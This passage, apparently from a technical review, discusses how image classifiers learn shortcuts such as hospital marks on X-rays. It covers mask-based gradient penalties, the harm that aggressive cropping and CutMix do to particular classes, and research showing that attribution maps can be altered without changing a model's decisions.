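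The table compares ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with four ways of using the masks. "Masked" trains only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff trains on the full images and penalises the distance between a hidden layer's values on each image and on its shuffled copy. GradMask and RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalise input gradients outside the mask. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the logits, and RRR uses the gradient of the sum of the log-probabilities. AUC is the same ranking measure as for the fake-face detectors, and 0.5 is chance. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover together.

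| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |

A model that used only the direction of the X-ray would score about 0.10 on the reversed pneumonia test, so the ordinary model's 0.20 suggests that it relied almost entirely on the shortcut. ActDiff raised this to 0.68, while its maps got slightly worse. GradMask had the best maps on that task, but its AUC was no better than chance. On a synthetic task, where the shortcut was a box in the corner of the image, models with better maps also generalised better. Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship on the real scans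 across ten random seeds.

One explanation is that two sites or directions may differ across the whole image, for example in overall contrast or sharpness. Such a cue affects every pixel, including those inside the mask, so a map of the regions a model uses can't separate it from the disease. Better-placed maps are therefore weak evidence of a better model, even if they are faithful.

None of these penalties compared the maps of two views, so the study doesn't show that matching maps across augmentations fails. ActDiff is the closest to consistency regularisation, and its result on pneumonia suggests that such training can help if the altered copy destroys the shortcut. But without the correlation, when there was no shortcut to remove, ActDiff did much worse than ordinary training, scoring 0.63 against 0.93 on hearts and 0.60 against 0.76 on pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues also used validation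 scans with the reversed correlation to decide when to stop training, which a hospital couldn't do without knowing the shift in advance.

### Telling the model what to ignore

Ghitu and colleagues get better results from annotations, mostly on tasks where the shortcut has a clear location. Their method needs a mask $u$ with a 1 for every irrelevant feature and a 0 for every relevant one. RRR, in their formulation, penalises the squared length of $u \odot \nabla_x f(x)$, which is the input gradient with the relevant entries set to zero. But a gradient that is zero at the training image may become large after a small change to the mark, so their method, R4, penalises the worst case nearby:

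$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| u \odot \nabla_x f(x + u \odot \xi) \big\|.$$

The search changes only the masked features. Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so one version takes the largest value over random samples, another searches with an adversarial attack, and a third, Cert-R4, computes an upper bound.

The published formulas for the sampling version and Cert-R4 measure how far the input gradient moves from its value on the original image, rather than how large the gradient is. Taken literally, these formulas would give the hospital-mark classifier a penalty of zero, since its gradient never moves. The theory behind R4 needs gradients to be small as well as stable, so the code may differ from the formulas.

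The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. Decoy MNIST adds a grey patch whose shade matches the digit's label only in training. In the skin cancer data, about half the benign images contain coloured patches, and in the plant data the shortcut is the background.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin cancer | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% ± 1.7 | 51.7% ± 3.1 | 52.5% ± 10.0 |
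| RRR | 85.4% ± 5.9 | 63.0% ± 4.1 | 64.8% ± 20.6 |
| Best earlier method | 88.1% ± 1.9 | 70.9% ± 2.1 | 76.0% ± 5.1 |
| R4, random samples | 88.9% ± 1.4 | 78.2% ± 4.5 | 66.5% ± 29.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% ± 0.4 | 71.5% ± 9.2 | 82.3% ± 1.1 |

The gains over ordinary training are large, but the best version of R4 varies by dataset. Cert-R4's advantage on skin cancer is well within the spread of results. RRR does much better here than on the X-rays, probably because a patch is easier to mask than a difference between hospitals.

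Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough, and that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most harm because they also suppressed relevant features, while those that were too small made little difference.

Part of the benefit in this line of work may come from weight decay, which penalises large weights and needs no masks. When Ghitu and colleagues removed masks but left weight decay unchanged, accuracy barely changed for any method that used weight decay. Cert-R4 did not use weight decay in their test with fewer masks. Ghitu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that loses one of several shortcuts may rely more on another.

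### When the views should disagree

An augmentation can also remove what the label refers to. The standard random crop for training image classifiers keeps as little as 8% of the picture, so a crop of a car may show only a wheel. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) that a model trained on such crops learns to predict "car" for ordinary photographs of wheels. This lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class, although the faulty crops come from the "car" class.

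The ResNet-50 networks were trained on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes. The 50 harmed classes in the table are the ones that lost the most accuracy with strong cropping.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (at least 8% of the image) | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild (at least 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| Strong, but none for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Strong, but milder for 50 classes that attract false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% |

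Exempting the harmed classes from cropping lowered their accuracy further, as one would expect from the car example, because the crops that cause the confusion come from other classes. Weakening the crops for those other classes recovered about half of the harmed classes' lost accuracy while barely lowering the average. Kirichenko and colleagues seem to have chosen which classes to adjust using the same validation images they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

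Some of the harm is an artefact of the labels. ImageNet gives each image one label, even if it shows several objects or the classes are near-synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When Kirichenko and colleagues counted any valid label as correct, the average accuracy drop for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. But strong cropping also caused real errors, such as confusing bath towels with pillows.

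These networks had no matching penalty, but adding one would build in the same assumption that the car and the wheel crop are interchangeable. An input-gradient penalty would also discourage the model from using the rest of the car, by the earlier argument about crops.

Mixing images can produce wrong labels. CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with the same rectangle from another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *IPF-RDA*, point out that the pasted rectangle may contain only background. If a rectangle of grass from a dog photograph covers 70% of a cat photograph, the label is 70% dog even though the image contains no dog.

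Strong crops can still help when training is long, however. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 vision transformers on ImageNet and found that the best crop strength depends on training length. Weakening the crops by raising their minimum size from 2.5% to 25% of the image improved accuracy from 67.1% to 69.7% after 30 epochs, but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.9% after 300. These are averages over all classes, which can hide the kind of damage that Kirichenko and colleagues measured.

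Chou also found that longer training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels, regardless of the distribution of crop sizes. Researchers who attribute tidier maps to a matching penalty should therefore compare models trained for the same number of epochs.

### New explanations, same decisions

Even when the augmentation is sound, a model can satisfy a penalty on its attribution maps without changing the evidence it uses. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with an extra loss term that altered their attribution maps. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, and the maps were also altered for images the models had not seen. Changing the maps from one attribution method often changed those from another, though not for every combination of network and method.

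To check whether the altered model also relied on different evidence, the researchers perturbed image regions in the order given by the original maps. In the network they tested this way, the original and altered models' predictions worsened almost identically. The altered model apparently still relied on the same parts of the image, while its new maps highlighted regions less important than randomly chosen ones.

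Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why this is possible. Real images occupy a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The data determine how a model's output changes along this surface, but not in directions that leave it, and most directions do. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has input gradients close to almost any chosen target. If the surface has $d$ dimensions and the space has $D$, the mean squared error between the gradients and the target is at most $d/D$, with gradient entries scaled to lie between -0.5 and 0.5. For images with 3,072 values that vary in only 30 independent ways, this bound is about 0.01.

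The result is broader than the logit-shift argument, because it also covers the difference between two logits. It doesn't cover parameter gradients.

A matching penalty rewards any change that makes the maps agree, even though it isn't designed to deceive anyone. The target maps in the theorem could be ones that match across views, but the theorem shows only that models with such maps exist. Heo and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary training can find models with altered maps and nearly unchanged accuracy when the loss rewards the alteration, though their loss did not compare views.

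Both papers suggest ways to make this manipulation harder. Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the explanation that lies along the data surface, which makes it much more robust. Heo and colleagues found that maps averaged over many noisy copies of an image were harder to alter, and the model lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy before the change looked convincing. A matching penalty could use either idea. Neither would catch the hospital's mark, because its presence is a real difference between scans and it survives the noise.

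A low penalty shows that one kind of gradient, or a map built from it, is similar for an input and the augmentations used in training. It is not evidence about how the model decides. As the earlier counterexamples showed, matching input gradients don't guarantee matching decisions. Yang and colleagues add that where the loss has little curvature, a small perturbation can change the predicted class while barely changing the loss's input gradient.

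### Testing the decision itself

The natural response is to judge the model by its decisions under changed conditions and use the penalty only as a training aid. For the hospital classifier, this means moving the mark from one scan to another and counting how often the diagnosis changes. The diagnosis changes every time, even though the gradients for a scan and its brightened copy match perfectly.

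To detect harm to particular classes, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' false positives and false negatives for each class. The false positives identify the class whose augmentation needs changing, which average accuracy can't do.

Such tests detect a shortcut only if it fails on the test data. Scans from a third hospital would expose the classifier's reliance on marks if that hospital used no marks, or used them on healthy and sick patients alike. If that hospital also marked mostly its sickest patients, the classifier would pass the test.
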